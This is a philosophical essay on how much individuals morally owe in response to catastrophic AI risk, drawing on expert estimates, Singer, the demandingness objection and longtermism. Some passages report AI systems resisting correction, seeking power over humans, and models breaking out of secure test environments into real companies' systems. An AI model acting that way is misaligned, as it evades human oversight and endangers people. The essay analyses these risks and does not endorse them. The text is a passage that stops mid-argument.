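# How much morality can demand of individuals in response to catastrophic AI risk

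## The question and four people who face it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence kills or permanently disempowers much or all of humanity. Its worst form is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that no later generation could escape. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both believers and critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, usually with extinction in mind. The paper sorts the scenarios into two kinds. In one, people cause the disaster with the help of AI, by accident or on purpose, for instance when a small group uses a model's expert knowledge to make a lethal pathogen. In the other, an AI system more capable than its makers pursues goals that conflict with human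 interests and resists correction.

Governments could do more about catastrophic AI risk than any private person. But the risk comes from the work of particular people, in jobs that others could take or leave, and some of these people now say publicly that the technology they build might kill everyone. Anyone who believes them has to ask what that means for their own life. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admitted that he had put off reading about the subject because he feared the duties it might bring. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman had already decided to act. When he received a Fields Medal, one of the highest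 honours in mathematics, in the summer of 2026, Tsimerman announced that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. He feared extinction, but he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

### How insiders and researchers rate the risk

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Alignment is the task of giving AI systems aims that their makers would endorse. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company with a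 public warning. GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how extinction would come about.

Colleagues and rivals backed him. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) give further figures, which differ in size and in what they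 measure.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome and period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | all humans killed, within a decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction, no period given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction, no period given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
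| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | below 0.01% | "doom", variously defined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | "doom", variously defined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

People who warn of catastrophe can be sincere and still be wrong about the numbers. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People who were already worried are also more likely to go into safety work. These are better reasons for caution than critics' suspicion that the warnings are marketing, meant to make the product seem powerful. That suspicion fits poorly with an employee's admission that his own company has no plan for controlling its product.

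Surveys of the wider field offer a partial check. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. Asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. Almost half gave at least 10 percent, and a quarter gave zero. One subset of respondents, asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment through a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. Yet a different subset gave a median of only 5 percent for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, which ought to be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that chance differences between the subsets might explain the gap. Nolan compared Hubinger's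 figure to the 10 percent, but Hubinger's claim is much stronger, because he spoke of everyone dying within ten years, while the respondents had no deadline and could count disempowerment.

The group repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents, and the medians were again 5 or 10 percent. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to the charge of bias in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that an excess of worried researchers cannot explain the result, because respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5 percent. This supports the claim that the figure is representative, but not that it is accurate, since people who have barely considered a question are unlikely to forecast it well. Grace treats the answers as rough estimates.

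O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use. On another question, 87 percent said that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks. These results don't contradict the earlier surveys, because a researcher can think extinction 5 percent likely and still worry most about fraud and disinformation, which are already happening. All these answers predate the large advances in AI of 2025 and 2026.

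### Why others put the risk much lower

Some of the disagreement may arise because some people know the arguments better than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unconcerned because they haven't encountered the arguments, or they may not have read about the arguments because they find the concern silly.

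The philosopher David Thorstad has read up on it and remains unconvinced. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines an argument by Joe Carlsmith, which runs as follows. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act in pursuit of goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
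4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion needs all six premises, so modest doubts about each can make it unlikely. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the conclusion a 26 percent chance. At 50 percent for each premise, that falls to less than 2 percent.

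Thorstad questions the third and fourth premises. Power is useful for almost any goal, but an agent may have other goals that restrain it. Money would serve many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For catastrophe to occur, AI systems would have to care so little about the consequences that they would disempower everyone. He thinks the known examples of training gone wrong do not come close to showing this. Many involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened, while current language models can explain why that is a mistake.

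Events in 2026 weaken this reassurance somewhat, because they show that a system that can explain good conduct does not always practise it. Marks pointed to models from several developers that had, without being asked, broken out of secure test environments and into real companies' systems, as Nolan reported. Still, Thorstad's argument is about evidence of AI seeking control over humanity, and breaking out of a test environment is far from that.

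The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts a later step. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he says he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually but has never seen a convincing account of how it would kill everyone. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions named no mechanism. The objection is strongest against literal extinction and weaker against an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people, which this report also counts as a catastrophe.

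Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and attracts investors to the companies it condemns. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the rise in investment, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. Even if the critics were right about its effects, a catastrophe would be just as likely.

If the estimated risk is lower, less is at stake, but the moral question remains. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With eight billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, a 1 percent chance to 80 million, and a 0.01 percent chance to 800,000. Any one person could reduce these totals by at most a tiny fraction.

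### What morality might require

An act is obligatory if not doing it would be wrong, and permissible if doing it would not be wrong. Some permissible acts are supererogatory, which means they are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Giving a kidney to a stranger is a common example. When people praise Tsimerman for leaving mathematics, they may mean only that he did something admirable, not that other mathematicians act wrongly by staying.

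Most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than beneficence, the part of morality concerned with helping them. They think a woman may spend money on a holiday instead of a stranger's operation, but may not steal the stranger's savings to pay for the holiday. Similarly, an engineer who trains a dangerous system helps to create a risk, while a bystander who ignores the news fails to reduce one. A separate body of theory addresses whether exposing people to a chance of harm wrongs them even if the harm never comes. In practice, the line between creating a risk and ignoring it is blurred, because bystanders buy AI subscriptions and hold AI shares in their pensions.

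Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all later generations from existing. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now, gives great weight to the lives that would never begin. Others deny that their absence is a loss. Thorstad cites the philosophers Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the view that adding people with good lives does not make the world better. The case for concern does not depend on longtermism. Gowers estimates that if mathematicians together cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive.

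### Four people

Suppose four people have read the arguments and all believe the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is at least a few percent. The people and their finances are invented.

The first is a nurse with two children who earns $60,000 a year, about the average where she lives. Her training has nothing to do with AI, though she pays $20 a month for a chatbot. She might be morally obliged to vote with the issue in mind, write to her representative, join a march or give money. Writing a letter would take an evening. Giving a tenth of her income would take $6,000 a year, which is what the family spends on its holiday plus most of what she saves.

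A 32-year-old software engineer earns $180,000 a year writing payment systems, and he could retrain for safety research. He would live for a year on a $50,000 grant and then, if someone hired him, earn $110,000 a year. Over ten years the change would cost him $760,000 in pay. He would also give up work he likes, his partner would have to move, and he might be mediocre at the new job. He could instead keep his current job and donate part of his salary.

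The researcher trains new models at a leading AI company for $700,000 a year, half of it in shares. People might ask her to resign, to refuse certain projects, to transfer to a safety team or to tell the public what she knows. Resigning would cost her most of that income, and she might lose friends and future employers by speaking out. She could still earn a comfortable living elsewhere. Unlike the nurse and the engineer, she faces a demand to stop doing something as well as to help. She suspects the company would fill her post within a month.

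An early employee of another AI company has left his job and holds $50 million in its shares. Such fortunes exist. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. If he gave away $45 million, nine-tenths of his wealth, his daily life would hardly have to change, because he would still have more than the nurse will earn in eighty years. His money also comes from the industry that creates the risk, and it grows when that industry does.

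What these four should do depends on how much people owe in total and on who owes it, two questions that are easy to confuse. Someone might hold that humanity must spend hundreds of billions of dollars on reducing the risk, but that the nurse owes none of it because the companies and their shareholders should pay. Someone else might think that little effort is needed in total and still conclude that the engineer must change career, because few others have his skills. If Hubinger's estimate is right, that is a strong reason to think people owe a great deal in total, but it leaves open how much each of the four owes.

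## When a moral demand is too great

The best-known argument that individuals owe a great deal to strangers in danger is the philosopher Peter Singer's argument about famine. By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. Singer argued that people in rich countries acted wrongly when they bought luxuries while refugees died for lack of food and medicine. His reasoning applies to any grave harm that people can prevent, so it could also apply to catastrophic AI risk.

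### Singer's argument

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. Anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving money, and much of what they would give up is far less important.
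4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

Premise 2 is the controversial one. Singer defines "comparable moral importance" so that the premise never requires anyone to cause an equally bad result, do something wrong in itself or neglect an equally great good. In his example, a person walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. The passer-by ought to wade in and save the child, because muddy clothes hardly matter compared with the child's death.

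Singer offers a strong and a weak version of the principle. Under the strong version, which he thinks is correct, people must keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieves. That would leave them almost as poor as the refugees. Under the weak version, they must prevent very bad things whenever they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Singer uses the weak version because it is harder to deny and still rules out buying new clothes just to look smart. The nurse would then probably have to give up some small pleasures but could keep the family holiday, if time with her children is morally significant. The strong version could require her to give up the holiday too, if the money would do enough good elsewhere.

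On either version, distance makes no difference, and neither does the number of other people who could help. Singer considers the objection that nobody owes more than £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough for the refugees. He replies that this would follow only if everyone actually gave £5, which they do not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, Singer's pond case cannot establish the strong version of his principle, because the rescuer only muddies her clothes. That would take a case in which she had to lose both legs to save the child, and far fewer people would call such a rescue obligatory. The pond case also differs from charity because the child is close and visible, and no one else can help. Suppose the passer-by is hurrying to make a donation that cannot wait and will save two lives. If rescue were just one way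 of doing good, she should leave the child to drown. Many people think that would be wrong, which suggests that the duty of emergency rescue is separate from the duty of beneficence and stricter.

AI risk resembles the pond case less than famine does. A donation to a relief fund feeds someone, but a donation to safety research at most lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and the donor will never be able to identify anyone it saved. So someone can accept premise 2 and still doubt that premise 3 holds for AI.

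### The objection and its premises

Singer accepts that his principle would have people working full time to relieve great suffering, as long as the world contains so much of it. Critics take this as a reason to reject such principles. Their demandingness objection, the argument that a moral theory is false because it asks too much of the people who follow it, usually targets consequentialism. Consequentialists hold that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, counting everyone's interests equally. Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge consequences by well-being alone. Tanyi, in *The Case for Authority*, adopts this statement of the objection from the philosopher Tim Mulgan:

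1. Consequentialism makes a certain demand.
2. That demand is intuitively unacceptable.
3. So consequentialism makes intuitively unacceptable demands.
4. If a moral theory makes unacceptable demands, we have reason to reject it.
5. So we have reason to reject consequentialism.

Some consequentialists deny premise 1. They say that people know most about the needs of their own family and friends, and so do the most good by helping them, or that people abandon very strict rules, and so do more good by following milder ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that a well-off man can hardly doubt that $1,000 will do more for starving people than for his family, and that the best mild rule might still be very demanding. For AI risk, whether the premise holds depends on what a person can achieve. If the nurse cannot affect the risk, consequentialism does not require her to try,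 though she might then owe the money to another cause.

Hardly anyone denies premise 2, because the intuition is so common. But premise 4 concerns demands that really are unacceptable, so the argument works only if the intuition is good evidence that they are. Singer suspects that the intuition reflects custom. He says that where people think a rich man very generous for giving 5 percent of his income, a proposal to give half will sound absurd. He cites Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a person has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor.

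Moral theories other than consequentialism can also demand too much. The philosopher W. D. Ross recognised separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but he thought people must do as much good as they can within those limits. A follower of Ross could not steal to fund AI safety, but might have to give away almost everything she earned.

### What "demanding" can mean

In *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, Cullity (2009) distinguishes the depth of a moral demand from its breadth. Depth is how much of their own welfare people must give up, and breadth is how much of their lives the demand governs. Giving a kidney is a deep sacrifice but leaves most of a person's life unaffected. A rule that people must always do what is morally best governs every hour, even when obeying it requires little sacrifice. Demands also differ in how long they last and in how hard people find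 it to make themselves comply.

The shareholder could give away $45 million in an afternoon and live much as before, although he might find the decision very hard. The researcher could issue a public warning in a day, but she might permanently lose friends over it. The engineer's change of career would be deep and broad, since it would cut his income and fill most of his working hours for years. Giving $6,000 once would be a modest sacrifice for the nurse, but giving it every year would be a larger one.

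Small demands can add up to a large one. Cullity points out that if people must save a life whenever the sacrifice is trivial, and there is always another life to save, they will end up giving away nearly everything. This conclusion doesn't depend on consequentialism, and letting people give their own interests more weight doesn't avoid it if they must still make each small sacrifice. Cullity's solution is to judge the total sacrifice, so that someone deciding whether to give again may take into account what she has already given.

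Cullity defends this by appealing to our duties to help each other. We can owe people help with friendships and lifelong projects as well as with survival. But we can't owe someone help in getting something that it would be wrong for them to have. So if we owe others help with their friendships and projects, it must be permissible for them to pursue these things, and therefore for us too. He concedes that someone could avoid his conclusion by denying that we owe each other this kind of help. That person's morality would be much stricter than usual about saving lives and much laxer about everything else.

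### Why should a cost to the helper cancel a duty?

In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan grants that almost everyone believes there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, but he wants a reason for it beyond intuition. The reason must explain why people may sometimes refuse to do what is best. It must also leave them obliged to help when the sacrifice is small, and free to make a larger one if they wish.

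Kagan finds that the available explanations fail. David Heyd held that reasons to help others and reasons to pursue one's own ends cannot be compared in strength. This would explain why people may choose either, but then nobody could be obliged to save a life, even when they would give up nothing by doing so. Thomas Nagel held that people's reasons to pursue their own projects can outweigh their reasons to help, but then it is hard to see how they could still be free to help. If Tsimerman's reasons to stay in mathematics had been stronger, his move to AI safety would look like a mistake, yet most people would think it admirable.

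Another of Kagan's examples is relevant to people who work at AI companies. Most of us think nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose this is because people may give their own interests extra weight, as Samuel Scheffler proposed. Then a man would also be allowed to kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000, since the money at stake and the number of deaths are the same in both cases. To avoid this result, a theory needs a separate rule against doing harm. The researcher's salary may therefore be a good reason not to give up her job to help others without being a good reason to continue endangering them.

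Kagan concludes that if no defence of a limit on morality's demands succeeds, the intuition that there is one may be mistaken. His challenge is serious but not decisive, because he examined only three authors, and someone might take the permission to live one's own life as basic, just as others take the duty to help as basic.

Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* criticizes how the objection counts costs. Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Critics say that consequentialism demands too much of Joe by requiring him to donate. But if a moral theory permits him to keep both kidneys, Sally dies, and she loses far more than he would have. Her loss is a passive cost, which is a cost people bear because a moral theory permits others to keep their resources. Sobel argues that the objection seems convincing only to people who already think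 the costs of obeying a duty matter more than the costs of going without help. Anyone who thinks this has already rejected consequentialism, so the objection can't be the reason for rejecting it.

Critics might object that the demands are relentless and that people need regular breaks from morality. Sobel replies that people who go without help still suffer during those breaks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Sobel that a duty can be demanding only for the person who has it. A man who must not kill an innocent person even to save his own life has a very demanding duty, although it only requires him to let himself die. This shows that the objection does not depend on the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. But it does not explain why Joe's loss should count for more than Sally's, and without that explanation we cannot conclude from the size of a sacrifice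 that it is too large.

Another defence of utilitarianism is that it demands so much because of the state of the world. Bernard Williams argued that utilitarians must give up their integrity, because they have to drop their deepest commitments whenever doing so would produce more good. Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, replies that in the present state of the world, integrity itself commits people to extremely demanding obligations. She describes that state as a constant emergency, in which well-off people can always help someone whose vital interests are under threat. Peter Railton similarly says that consequentialism would disrupt people's lives much less if wealth were more equally distributed and governments were less repressive. If they are right, utilitarianism's demands reflect current conditions and are not a flaw in the theory.

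Ashford later applied the point to contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. In *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* (2003), she argues that, in the world as it is, contractualism requires people to do about as much for those in need as utilitarianism does. She says utilitarianism would be considerably less demanding in a better world, while contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any world that people could realistically bring about.

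### When the beneficiaries do not exist yet

Sobel, Ashford and Railton were thinking of people now alive. Mogensen argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that their defences are much weaker once future generations count. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ people will live in the future. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being would then put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of relieving poverty.

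Against the appeal to emergency, Mogensen describes an economic model with no emergency in it. Everyone in a generation is equally rich. Each generation consumes part of its capital and saves the rest, which earns a return *r*. In each period there is a small chance δ that humanity goes extinct. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The share of output that a generation should save, if it gives future people's well-being equal weight, is approximately

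(*r* − δ) / (η*r*).

With a return of 4 percent, an extinction risk of 0.1 percent and η equal to 1, the required saving rate is 97.5 percent. The model is crude, and some economists object that it ignores gains in productivity that come without saving. But in a more realistic model by James Mirrlees, people still save up to half of their net income. Setting η to 2 would halve the first figure to about 49 percent, but it would make duties to the poor more extreme. A person who consumes $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to spare someone on $360 a loss of 1 percent. Even in a peaceful, growing world without poverty, a utilitarian can face extreme demands to save.

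Passive costs also change when our choices affect the long-run future. Sally can complain because she exists and would have lived if Joe had helped. But actions that alter the long-run future also alter which people are born. If we act badly, the people who then live may have worse lives than others would have had, but they would never have existed if we had acted well. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that our choice imposed a cost on them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If humanity dies out, later generations never exist to bear any cost, while poor people alive today lose help that utilitarians would send to the future instead. Mogensen had found the appeal to passive costs especially convincing, and losing it made utilitarianism seem less plausible to him.

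His replies apply to only part of the case for reducing AI risk. Most of the people a catastrophe in the next ten years would kill are already alive, and nothing anyone does now will change who they are, so they can make the same complaint as Sally. Gowers counted only such people when he estimated what mathematicians could achieve. A technology that might kill them all within a decade would also be an emergency in Ashford's sense. Mogensen's argument applies to the further sacrifices people might have to make for the 10¹⁶, which could continue long after the danger to the living had passed.

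### When the person who sacrifices is also in danger

The nurse and her children would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, whereas Joe will live whether or not he gives up a kidney, and the passer-by is not drowning. Sobel observes that a theory may burden people when they act on it and benefit them when others do. He says ignoring this benefit is like rejecting a tax code because taxes are high without looking at what the taxes fund.

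Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 million people each gave $6,000, and that the resulting $600 billion cut everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point. If the nurse would pay $50 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, then at the same rate that reduction is worth $50,000 to her, far more than she gave, even before counting her children's safety. But if she gave alone and achieved one hundred-millionth of the reduction, the improvement in her own safety would be worth a twentieth of a cent to her. Sharing the danger therefore makes a demand on everyone much easier to accept, but it hardly offsets the sacrifice of someone who acts while others do nothing.

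Cullity says his argument for a limit on sacrifice does not excuse a citizen who refuses to join a justified war of self-defence while others risk their lives to protect everybody. The argument shows only that people may protect themselves, alone or together, and not that one of them may leave the fighting to the rest. The nurse has no comparable effort to join. A closer parallel is Cullity's example of a letter-writing campaign against a government's immigration detention policy. The cause is important and writing a letter takes little effort, but the campaign will probably fail, and he thinks it is unclear whether people must take part. Refusing to write a letter about AI would be harder to justify if there were good evidence that such letters influence legislators.

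### How long the sacrifice would last

People accept sacrifices in an emergency that they would refuse as a way of life, and some forecasters now think the decisive period for AI will be short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their reason is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI is helping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects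 superintelligence by 2030, but also that there are many sceptics.

If the critical period lasted two years, the engineer would lose $200,000 in pay instead of $760,000. He might not have kept his old salary anyway. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave mid-2028 as one forecaster's median date for AI that leading AI companies would value more than all their human software engineers. Tanyi notes that one way to measure a sacrifice is against what a person could otherwise expect to have. By that measure, a programmer who expects to lose his job gives up less by leaving it.

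But a short deadline also reduces what he could achieve. He needs a year to retrain, so he would start work at the end of 2027, perhaps after AI had overtaken the best human researchers. If time is short, the strongest demands fall on people who can already do something useful, such as the researcher, who could speak out this week, and the shareholder, who could give as soon as he can sell his shares.

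It also becomes harder to justify doing less because of exhaustion. Singer allowed that people who wear themselves out do less good in the end, which is a good reason to pace oneself over a forty-year career but a weak one for taking it easy during a decisive six months. Even if the nurse thought a catastrophe could come very soon, though, that would not justify spending all her savings now. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, she still has a 90 percent chance of needing her pension.

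The forecasts are also unstable. The April update had moved that median forward from late 2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported that the forecast dates had hardly changed, but by November they had moved sharply closer. They could move back. The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher might also begin the most dangerous period instead of ending it. If the engineer works through one two-year emergency and then hears that another has begun, he faces the repeated demand that Cullity describes, but for years of his life instead of donations. Anyone who asks him to give up a great deal because it will be brief should therefore count the years he has already given.

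## What one person's effort is worth in expected lives

How many years the engineer owes depends partly on how much good he would do in them. Act-consequentialists judge each act by its own consequences, and where these are uncertain they usually go by expected value. They can get from a minute change in risk to a very large duty:

1. People ought to do whatever has the greatest expected value, counting everyone's interests equally.
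2. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people.
3. So an effort that lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by one in a billion saves 8 lives in expectation.
4. Eight lives matter far more than one person's money, career or free time.
5. So anyone who can make such an effort must make it, unless they could do even more good in another way.

The change in step 3, from a 10 percent risk to 9.9999999 percent, would be too small for anyone to notice. But an act-consequentialist treats eight expected deaths like eight certain ones, and few people think they may let eight strangers die rather than give up a holiday. Like Singer's strong principle, the argument also applies again after each effort.

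Suppose again that 100 million people each gave $6,000 and together lowered the risk by one percentage point. If every gift contributes equally, the nurse's gift lowers the risk by one in 10 billion and saves 0.8 lives in expectation. The shareholder's $45 million is 7,500 times as much and would save 6,000. An act-consequentialist would still tell both of them to spend the money on fighting malaria instead if that would save more lives.

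This sum counts only people now alive, but that may be enough to justify government spending on prevention. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports it. They think the longtermist argument is unsuitable for a democracy, since it would justify reducing the risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by Jones that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to avert catastrophic AI risk is worthwhile. That estimate concerns what a society should spend, so a citizen could accept it without being obliged to give 1 percent of her own income.

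### Adding people who do not exist yet

The expected number of lives saved is much larger if future people count. Mogensen's figure of 10¹⁶ lives over the next billion years comes from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation. The nurse's gift, which saved less than one life in expectation when only living people counted, would save a million.

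Bostrom called this figure conservative. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴, because people might settle other planets and conscious minds might run on computers. Even a 0.01 percent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, so the most extravagant scenario dominates the total. They expect this to look suspicious, so they also use a figure of 10¹⁴, which excludes space settlement and digital minds.

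All these calculations assume total utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being and so counts a happy life that never begins as a loss. Many people reject this theory, but Mogensen argues that rejecting it is not enough to avoid the large numbers, and he tests two other theories.

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being, so extra people add nothing if they are only as happy as everyone else. But when later people are very numerous, their well-being largely determines the average. Mogensen imagines a trillion people across history, each with a well-being of 10, except that 1,000 people living early on will have a well-being of 0 unless someone cures them. The cure would add 10,000 units of well-being. Making the 900 billion people still to come 1 percent happier would add 90 billion units, so a chance of about one in nine million of doing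 that is worth as much as the cure.

A different theory holds that creating happy people is neither good nor bad, while creating people whose lives are not worth living is bad. Mogensen's example is infantile Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal illness that affects one newborn in 320,000. Among 10¹⁶ people, more than 30 billion would have it. Lowering the rate by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would spare more children than there are people alive today.

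These arguments show that the far future matters on several theories, but not all of those theories favour preventing extinction. An average utilitarian would be indifferent to extinction if later people would have been about as happy as everyone up to now. Someone who cares only about preventing miserable lives might even see a longer future as a danger, because it would contain more of them. Both have more reason to worry about an AI-run tyranny or suffering digital minds than about extinction. Mogensen also admits that his arguments do not work at all on the view that populations of different sizes cannot be ranked. He finds this view implausible because it implies that a world full of bliss is no better than a slightly larger world full of suffering.

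Others reject longtermism because helping the far future makes nobody better off (the non-identity problem). Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, shows what this view implies by comparing two outcomes. In the first, people now alive have very good lives, and a much larger number of later people have lives that are merely okay. In the second, people now alive have okay lives, and at least as many later people as in the first, all of them different individuals, have very good lives. The second outcome has more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality. Anyone who denies that it is better must accept that an outcome can have all three advantages and still not be better. Wilkinson concludes that critics of longtermism would do better to dispute the facts, such as whether anyone can influence the far future.

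### Whether an AI catastrophe would leave the future empty

If AI systems killed everyone, they would still exist afterwards, whereas an asteroid might leave a dead planet. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, expects that the AIs would build their own civilisation and might spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but the vast future in Bostrom's calculation would still happen, with AIs in place of humans.

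The usual objection is that AI systems might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain nobody whose life could go well or badly. Barnett thinks it is a confusion to suppose that only biological brains can give rise to minds that matter. He adds that even if the objection were right, those who want to delay AI would have to show that delay permanently changes the course of history instead of postponing the same result. He sees no reason to trust predictions about billions of years when experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty.

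Greaves and MacAskill agree that a world ruled by AI could be very populous, but they draw the opposite conclusion. A ruling AI could copy itself and would never die, so its goals might determine how well everyone's lives went for as long as civilisation lasted. If people can influence those goals now, the effects would not fade. The dispute is about whether anyone can predictably do so. Multiplying a reduction in AI risk by 10¹⁶ requires the claim that AI successors would have much worse lives than humans would, or no inner lives at all. That may be true, but the calculation for people alive today does not depend on it.

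### Thorstad's model

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects to the multiplication itself, even for someone who accepts total utilitarianism. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's sum concerns the risk over the whole billion years. Surviving an AI catastrophe this century does not secure the 10¹⁶ lives, because people would then have to survive ten million more centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the present figure at 15 to 20 percent.

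He works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in each century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

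Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for what may follow, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

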